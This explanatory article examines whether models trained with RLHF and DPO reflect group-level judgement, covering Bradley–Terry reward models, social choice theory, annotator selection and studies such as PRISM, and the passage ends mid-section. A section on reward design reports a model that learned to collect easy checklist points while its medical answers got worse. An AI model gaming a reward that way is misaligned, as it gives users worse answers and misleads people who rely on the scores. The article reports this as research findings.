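# Do models trained on aggregated human preferences reflect group-level judgement?

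## How people's comparisons train a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, they fit it to very large collections of text, which produces a base model that continues a document the way such documents usually continue. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Part of this work relies on people who read pairs of answers and mark the better one. The best-known method that uses such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's recorded preferences favour.

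Annotators are the people who make the comparisons. A developer trains a single model on the choices of many annotators, who disagree fairly often. Whether the model reflects the judgement of the group, of each annotator individually, or of neither depends first on how the training procedure combines their choices.

A base model already reflects people in one sense, since people wrote most of the text it was trained on, but that does not make it useful. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with a question about the capital of Germany. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for post-training that bears more directly on opinion. If half of all people hold a misconception, developers may want a model to contain information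 about it, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Preference training selects among the outputs a base model can produce rather than copying the spread of views in a population.

### From choices to scores

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user submits), and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the team generated four to nine responses from the model and had an annotator rank them, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

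The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for any prompt and response instead of text. In the final step, the assistant model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring responses more probable. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has 175 billion.

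Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. The chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten to every score changes none of them. A score therefore doesn't measure whether a response is good in absolute terms, and Lambert points out that annotators often choose between two correct answers or two wrong ones.

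Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1. The gap is the same if one annotator makes the comparison 100 times and chooses A 73 times, so it can't be used to tell a divided group from an undecided person.

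Some information about how strongly annotators prefer one response over another is also lost before fitting starts. In early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers then reduced each answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference to set a margin that the gap between the two responses' scores had to exceed. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

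### Training towards the score without drifting

A reward model is reliable only for text resembling the text its annotators compared. If the assistant model could chase the score freely, it might end up producing odd responses that score well for no good reason, or the same high-scoring response every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the probabilities that the model in training gives to responses, and π₀ for those of the starting model. Training then seeks to

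maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they coincide. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

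The new probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its scaled reward. Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is a good guide to what becomes of a disagreement among annotators. Take a prompt with just two possible responses and a score gap of 1 in favour of A, as when 73% of annotators prefer A. The probability of A after training depends on β and on the starting model:

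| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.98% |

The model reproduces the annotators' split in one cell of the table, and only because β is 1 and the starting probabilities are even. When the penalty is weak, the view of the 27% almost disappears from the outputs. When β is 1 but the starting model leans the other way, the response that most annotators rejected remains the more common one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to this kind of training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that an error in combining preferences that looks small in the scores can become large once a model is optimised against them.

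Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. The resulting formula for the annotator's choice contains only the language model's own probabilities and the starting ones. A developer can fit it directly to the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones, with the largest changes where the current probabilities order a pair wrongly. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as the older procedure or better on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It changes little about how judgements are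 pooled, because it uses the same data and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and the score is still implicit in the ratio of new to old probabilities.

### Where many people become one signal

The pipeline combines people's judgements in three places. The most visible is where several people label the same item. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats merging these labels as a separate step, which passes on either a yes-or-no verdict, usually the majority's, or the percentage. If three out of five annotators prefer A, the percentage supports a modest score gap of about 0.4. A majority label records only that A is better. Considered alone, that label has no best-fitting gap, so training would push the two scores apart until other data or the end of training stopped it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers use the majority label and discard the split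 as noise.

Often, though, there is no split vote to discard, because only one person judges each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues state that most of their comparisons were labelled by one annotator each, "for cost reasons". Training still combines the judgements that different people made about different items, because it fits one set of parameters to all of them and the reward model receives no information about who made which choice.

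Suppose every pair consists of a brief response and a detailed one, and the reward model has only one adjustable quantity, a bonus for brevity. One annotator labels 300 pairs and always prefers the brief response. Another labels 100 different pairs and always prefers the detailed one. The brief response is chosen in 75% of the comparisons, so the fitted bonus is about 1.1, and it applies to every prompt, including the 100 on which the only person asked wanted detail. The two annotators are evenly divided, but the first has three times the weight because they labelled three times as many pairs. A real reward model has billions of parameters and can favour brevity for some prompts and detail for others. This reduces the effect but does not remove it, because the comparisons are sparse and the model has to extend them to prompts and responses that nobody has judged. In the idealised case of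 unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward, this hidden pooling of annotators' preferences ranks responses as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models fitted to some people's choices could predict other people's. They divided their annotators into five groups, fitted the models to the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose data had been used in the fitting. Two annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The models had clearly captured more than the habits of particular individuals. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the general public's choices.

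The last merging of preferences happens when people use the finished model. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response, but not on who is asking. Two users who send the same text get the same probabilities for each response, whatever their views. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no one can train a system to suit everyone's preferences at once, and suggest that developers could condition models on the preferences of particular groups. They also acknowledge that the annotators' preferences were not the only ones that shaped the model. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

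### Human preferences in post-training now

Since InstructGPT, developers have combined human comparisons with other training signals. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a person comparing answers, checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable prompts. For R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek relied more heavily on checkable problems and used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage. Several recipes from 2026 train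 a set of specialist models, sometimes ten or more, and then train one final model to match them, so preferences recorded for a specialist affect the model people use only indirectly.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, chooses between the two responses. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. He adds in *Lecture 7* that the switch became practical only with models of about GPT-4's ability, because earlier ones were too unreliable. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human labels noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI labels consistent but biased. For claims about groups, ten thousand labels from one AI judge are therefore closer to one opinion repeated ten thousand times than to a poll.

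Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the AI judge a list of principles written by people, called the constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model also chooses between pairs of responses using a principle, and these choices replace human labels in the rest of the pipeline. Halpern and colleagues note that people still disagree, but now about which principles to include and what to do when they conflict. A newer variant replaces the general list with a rubric, a set of criteria for one prompt, often written by a language model.

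Developers still use human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution and crowd workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no proportions. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says preferences apply where there is no right answer to check, such as when choosing between two poems or two tones of voice. If that is correct, human comparisons may have lost influence in mathematics and coding but kept much of it over manner and contested questions, where it matters most whose judgement a model reflects.

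Nobody outside the companies can work out how much influence people's comparisons have. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. When researchers find that a commercial model leans towards some opinion, the lean may come from annotators, an AI judge, a written principle or the pre-training text, and published documents seldom show which.

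## What it means for a model to reflect a group's judgement

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, define a reward model as a voting rule whose score represents "the population's assessment of the quality" of a text. This definition assumes that a population has one such assessment. But "the population's assessment" could mean at least six things, which often conflict.

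### One question, six answers

Suppose people ask an assistant whether an adult can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. In the population concerned, 60% want a direct answer ("yes, at the normal doses"), and the other 40% want the same answer with caveats about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and cold remedies that already contain paracetamol.

If 60% of people prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer one with caveats, a model that reflects the majority's verdict gives the direct answer every time. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. One defence of majority rule is a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts any pattern of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and moves with the votes when people change their minds.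 The requirement to treat the options alike is easy to doubt here. Courts presume innocence, and a developer might likewise include caveats by default and drop them only if two thirds of people object, so 60% would not be enough. With more than two responses, there may be no majority verdict. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and three well-known voting rules pick three different winners.

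The average preference depends on how much people care as well as how many hold each preference. If each person in the 60% gains one unit from a direct answer and each person in the 40% gains two units from the caveats, the totals per hundred people are 60 and 80, so by this measure the model should always include the caveats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total utility is highest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, which ordinary majority rule achieves only if everyone's stakes are equal. Dai and Fleisig adapt a majority criterion to reward models. Their version requires one response to score higher than another if its average value across the population is higher by some margin, and they write that the average "captures the idea of majority preference". In this example, however, their criterion would favour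 the caveats, against the wishes of 60% of people.

A model could instead reproduce the opinion distribution, giving the direct answer in 60% of its replies and the caveats in 40%. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could let people choose between such mixtures, since any single answer to a controversial question leaves out something that one side considers relevant. They also discuss rules that select several answers, which the model could list together. A random mixture looks less attractive for the painkiller question. If the model chooses its reply without regard to who is asking, users get the kind of answer they want 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answers directly. But the mixture sometimes gives the minority the answer it wants.

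Predicting what the group thinks is a separate ability. A model can correctly report that about 60% of people want a direct answer and still answer the medical question in any style, just as a pollster can predict an election without voting for the winner. A test in which a model predicts survey results therefore measures something different from one in which it answers the survey itself.

Pooling votes may also help to find the right answer. Which reply leads fewer people to harm themselves, for example, is a matter of fact, and the votes are evidence about it. How good that evidence is depends on whether voters do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. If a trial found that readers of the direct answer more often took a double dose of paracetamol, that finding would override the vote, however large the majority, but it would not change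 what the majority had wanted when it voted.

Finally, the group might reach a judgement through discussion. A hundred people could discover that most of those who want caveats are mainly worried about cold remedies, and agree on a direct answer with a warning about those. That answer may have been nobody's first choice, and no formula could derive it from the 60–40 split, because it depends on reasons people had not yet shared. Comparisons made by annotators working alone don't record this kind of judgement.

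A developer could learn from a good survey what most people want, how strongly they want it and how opinion divides. The developer would need other grounds for concluding that the direct answer is medically safe, or that the respondents were entitled to decide how an assistant should talk to everyone else.

### Liking a response and judging it

A judgement makes a claim about something other than the speaker's own tastes, so it can be mistaken. "The short answer is accurate" and "the short answer is better for the patient" are judgements, while "I like the short answer more" reports a preference. When one annotator likes brevity and another likes detail, their reports can both be true, and the developer has to work out how to serve both people. But if one annotator says a dose is safe and another says it is dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer has a reason to find out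 which before counting votes.

People's preferences can be badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who would both rather fight a duel than not, because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their unanimous preference is a bad guide to what they should do because it rests on a mistaken belief about the odds. Many annotators' choices probably rest on mistaken beliefs in the same way. An annotator may pick the more confident of two answers because they believe it, and if that answer is false, the dataset records a factual error as a preference.

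Whether an annotator's click records a preference or a judgement depends largely on the instructions. The researchers behind the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), asked annotators in five countries for preferences, telling them to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". OpenAI asked the InstructGPT annotators for judgements, telling them to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of preference-based training, calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, meaning judgements of how good a response is as, for example, a harmless response or one that follows instructions. On this view, most RLHF comparisons don't record what annotators would want as users, and the data are only a means of teaching a model some standard.

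The same work distinguishes these judgements from welfare preferences, which concern what would be good for oneself, and from all-things-considered preferences, which also include moral and social considerations. If most users said they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, adding up their answers would make sense if the aim were to please users in the short term. But it would be a poor way to learn whether the model should generate such stories, considering everyone's interests.

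Even people who are all making judgements may not be judging the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two annotators may then disagree about whether a reply is helpful even though they agree about how informative, supportive and actionable it is. Checking each annotator's answers for consistency will not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still answer consistently. A developer might adapt the model to different users if people's values really differ, but should rewrite the question if annotators have read a word differently.

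### When majorities contradict themselves

A group's judgements can be inconsistent even when the questions are clear and each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rate a response, and all agree that it is good only if it is both accurate and useful.

| | Accurate? | Useful? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
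| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgements can break a rule even when every annotator has applied it correctly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where three judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. The court may find the defendant liable if it votes on each question and draws the conclusion from the results, but not liable if the same judges, with the same opinions, vote directly on liability.

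The conflict between a group's votes on individual criteria and its members' overall judgements can get worse with more criteria. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers all reject giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, although a majority accepts each of the three claims that would justify it. Similarly, suppose three annotators judge a response on accuracy, usefulness and safety, and each faults it on a different criterion. The response passes every criterion by two votes to one, but none of the annotators thinks it is good.

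A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgements into a complete and logically consistent set of group judgements while also meeting three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, it must give every member the same weight, and it must treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. Something has to go, and the ways out that they describe resemble things AI developers already do:

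- A group can give priority to the premises. A developer does this by collecting ratings for each criterion and calculating the overall rating from them.
- It can let one person settle conflicts, as researchers do when they rule on edge cases for annotators.
- It can demand a larger majority. With three linked propositions the threshold is more than two thirds, which for three annotators means all of them. The group in the table would then have no view on whether the response was accurate, useful or good.
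- It can discuss the matter until opinions are close enough that the majorities no longer conflict.

All of these are reasonable, but they can give different verdicts on the same response even when the three annotators' individual judgements don't change. So knowing each annotator's judgement isn't enough to determine the group's.

The order of the steps also matters for the scores that reward models produce, although List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements. In the table, two thirds of the annotators find the response accurate and two thirds find it useful, so the average over the criteria is 0.67, even though only a third find the response good.

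The way criteria are combined also affects what a model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and rewarded it with a weighted sum of points from a checklist. A language model judged the answers, so disagreement between people played no part. Qwen3-4B's score on this type of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to make up for missing the important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

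Keeping the checklist word for word but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for a single verdict on the whole list recovered nearly 40%. The researchers' full method, which rewrites the groups and adds conditions that void them, reached 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model, so the way points are added up explains only part of the loss. Coyne also cites earlier work in which ratings by aspect did better than overall ratings, so overall ratings are not always better. Conitzer and colleagues propose having people rate responses by principle, then separately training a model on how the principles combine. This would at least let people see and debate the combining step.

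### What annotators are for

Coyne asks why a developer should follow an annotator's judgement at all. He finds three answers in the literature, though they are usually unstated.

On the first view, annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and a designer who disagrees with a label can change it. A model trained on these labels is meant to reflect the designers, however many annotators there are. On the second view, annotators supply evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about what a community believes or values. A designer who disagrees then has a reason to reconsider. On the third view, annotators have authority, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority,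 but thinks a group might, provided that it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decision.

Each role calls for a different way of running the annotation:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Comparison with the designers' labels, or agreement between annotators | A majority label is usually enough |
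| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check fits, because real differences of opinion are expected | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

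The advice on facts is the weakest part of this. Annotators may agree because they all made the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Coyne treats comparison with the designers' labels as a sign of extension, but a developer could test annotators' knowledge with questions from a pharmacology handbook, without bringing in the designers' opinions.

Coyne considers authority and extension inconsistent. If designers choose annotators who agree with them and overrule any who differ, the annotators lack the independence that their authority would need. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards. The exception is when the designers want to track a fact or the community's opinion, in which case they should choose annotators who are good at that. Authority and evidence can go together. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's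 comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random.

He then sorts published work by these roles. InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. The OpenAI team wrote that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and it used agreement with its own labels to select annotators, with a soft cut-off of 75%. But the team also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which makes sense only if applicants might know something the researchers didn't.

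Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant under the evidence role. Anthropic let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", did not filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". It also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' judgements with the researchers' own. This classification seems less secure than the one for InstructGPT, because a developer would also let workers interpret the words for themselves if they were entitled to decide. In the passage Coyne quotes, Anthropic says it left the interpretation to them because it wanted to evaluate its training techniques rather than define the terms, so the team may not have had any of the three roles in mind.

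Coyne's examples of authority are research proposals. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer chooses which groups of annotators, and in what proportions, determine whether the system classes a comment as toxic. Since the developer picks the jury, this is a fairly weak kind of independence.

An annotator who has to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's, and the resulting data will probably mix all three. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. He offers no experimental evidence, and calls for research on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their work. He is more worried about companies that describe annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting and correcting them to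 agree with the designers. These companies then appear less responsible for harmful outputs, although they have kept control.

### Harmfulness as a hard case

Harmfulness is hard to place in Coyne's scheme because it seems to fit every role. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), an annotator given an instruction such as "avoid harm" must interpret the user's request, decide what the principle means in this case, and decide whether it outranks others, such as respect for free speech. The paper cites an analysis by Buyl and colleagues in which the priority principles had in practice differed across datasets and annotators.

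Suppose a representative panel of 20 annotators judges a joke that demeans a group making up 5% of the population. The panel's one member from that group calls the joke harmful, and the other 19 call it harmless. If the panel's role is extension, the answer depends on company policy, and the vote only helps to show whether the instructions were clear. If the vote is used as evidence about community views, the result is that 5% of people find the joke harmful, which may be accurate. If it is used as evidence about whether such jokes hurt people, her judgement could outweigh the other 19, since she is better placed to know. For this purpose, Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators rather than a proportional sample. If the panel has authority, the majority's judgement stands, but the vote can't establish whether it is fair for a majority to decide what a minority has to put up with.

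*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests choosing annotators from among the people most directly affected or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. The paper mentions two justifications, that affected people tend to know more about the harm and that they may have a stronger moral claim. If the affected people turn out to be wrong about the effects, a developer who gave them extra weight for their knowledge should remove it, but one who gave it because of their moral claim may have no reason to.

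Coyne proposes dividing harmfulness into separate questions. Whether advice on a drug dose is correct is a factual question that calls for evidence from people who know. Whether an expression is offensive depends on community standards, so the developer needs a good estimate of what the community thinks. Coyne thinks representatives of the public should decide whether a model takes a stance on a politically contested election, even where there is a fact about who won. He would largely leave tone of voice to the company, since the model is its product. In the painkiller case, a developer would consider whether leaving out the caveats leads to injuries separately from how brisk the reply should sound.

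This makes each question easier to answer, but developers still have to combine the answers into one reward. Coyne acknowledges that he leaves open how much each answer should count. He says only that developers can ask whether this decision, too, calls for extension, evidence or authority. The discursive dilemma also recurs here. A developer who calculates an overall score from separate verdicts on accuracy, offensiveness and tone gives priority to the premises, and the score may favour a response that most of the annotators would have rejected if asked to judge it as a whole.

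## Who the annotators are and how stable their answers are

A model trained on comparisons can only reflect the people who made them, whichever of Coyne's three roles the developer intends those people to have. In the cases developers have documented best, there were few annotators, and some were chosen partly because they agreed with the developer.

### Small pools, screened for agreement

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 InstructGPT annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a smaller core group at Anthropic, about 30 "select" workers who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of this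 group's comparisons in a given week. They opted in to more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task rather than by the hour, which gave them a reason to work quickly. Around 15 people therefore supplied most of the core group's data, and the payment scheme helped determine whose judgement counted most.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta used to select annotators for the model. The first tested language skills, and the last tested the ability to write good responses. To pass the second, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, some of them about sensitive topics. In the third, candidates graded and ranked material that Meta's team had already graded and ranked, and they had to match the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. People selected this way may apply Meta's standards reliably, but their agreement with Meta's team is no evidence that anyone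 else shares those standards.

Later documents give less detail about annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the companies described the annotation task's format but said little about how they chose and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data. The most detailed recent account is of Community Alignment, an open dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta collected its 233,319 comparisons in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Published documents don't show whether the annotator pools behind current commercial models are more like this one or Anthropic's 30 workers.

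Researchers have published agreement rates for several pools of annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports them for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, and *HREF* (2024) reports them for annotators who had passed a test of ten easy comparisons.

| Source | Who is compared | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | 72% |
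| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% |
| *HREF* | Each screened annotator with the rest | 67.0% |

Random choices would produce 50% agreement in the summary task. Screening doesn't explain the agreement among the InstructGPT annotators, since a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often. Agreement also varied with the kind of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of instruction in *HREF*.

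In the summary work, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have reached about 81% if the annotators had disagreed with the researchers independently of each other. The annotators may have shared some leanings that the researchers lacked, or the researcher's judgement may sometimes have been the unusual one.

### PRISM's broader sample

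For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a much wider range of people, recruiting 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through the survey platform Prolific in late 2023. The participants included samples matched to census data for the UK and the US. Each first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good.

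Almost everyone in the survey said that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Respondents varied widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven places in Asia and a third rose seven places in Africa. Chance also affected the ranking. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored fairly similarly. They also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less, and panels drawn from one group tended to leave others worse off. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the US population as a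 whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not white.

No model was the favourite of most participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four answers shown, well above the 25% expected from a random pick.

PRISM's sample is broader than its predecessors', but its participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also points out that participants can only choose among the answers that models offer them, a limit that recruiting more people would not remove. When models wrote sets of four answers to everyday prompts, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers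 that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Standard training methods struggled to learn a preference for traditional values from PRISM's answers, even though these came from 21 models.

A broad pool can also have few people answering any particular question. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how a whole population would answer, but popular RLHF datasets had too few people per item for their analysis. They instead asked 39 Thai crowdworkers the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes. When answers were on a five-point scale, a trained statistical method matched simple averaging with 44% fewer people. When answers were yes or no, it needed almost as many people as averaging. A choice between two responses is also binary, so developers who record only that choice probably can't make up for a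 small panel with better statistics.

### Training on one group's answers

If groups rate responses differently, training on each group's ratings should produce different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The model had no safety filtering. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the five-point scale.

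The team then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

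All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as about three to five percentage points. They are small compared with the effect of how the team handled disagreement between raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untrained model, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's feedback. Training only on items where all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but this version had far less data because raters disagreed on about 85% of items.

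The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model. It doesn't show that each model represented its raters, because the outcome measured was a score given by GPT-4o-mini, not the satisfaction of the women, conservatives or Black participants who had supplied the feedback. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Agreement about toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

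*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) also suggests that demographic labels capture little of the variation between people. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and many of the prompts were deliberately borderline. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once combinations of traits were included. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Balancing a panel by age, gender and politics therefore does fairly little to ensure that it covers the range of opinion about harm.

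### Answers without settled preferences behind them

Disagreement between two people is evidence of different preferences only if each would give the same answer again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test from October 2026 in which participants compared responses to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

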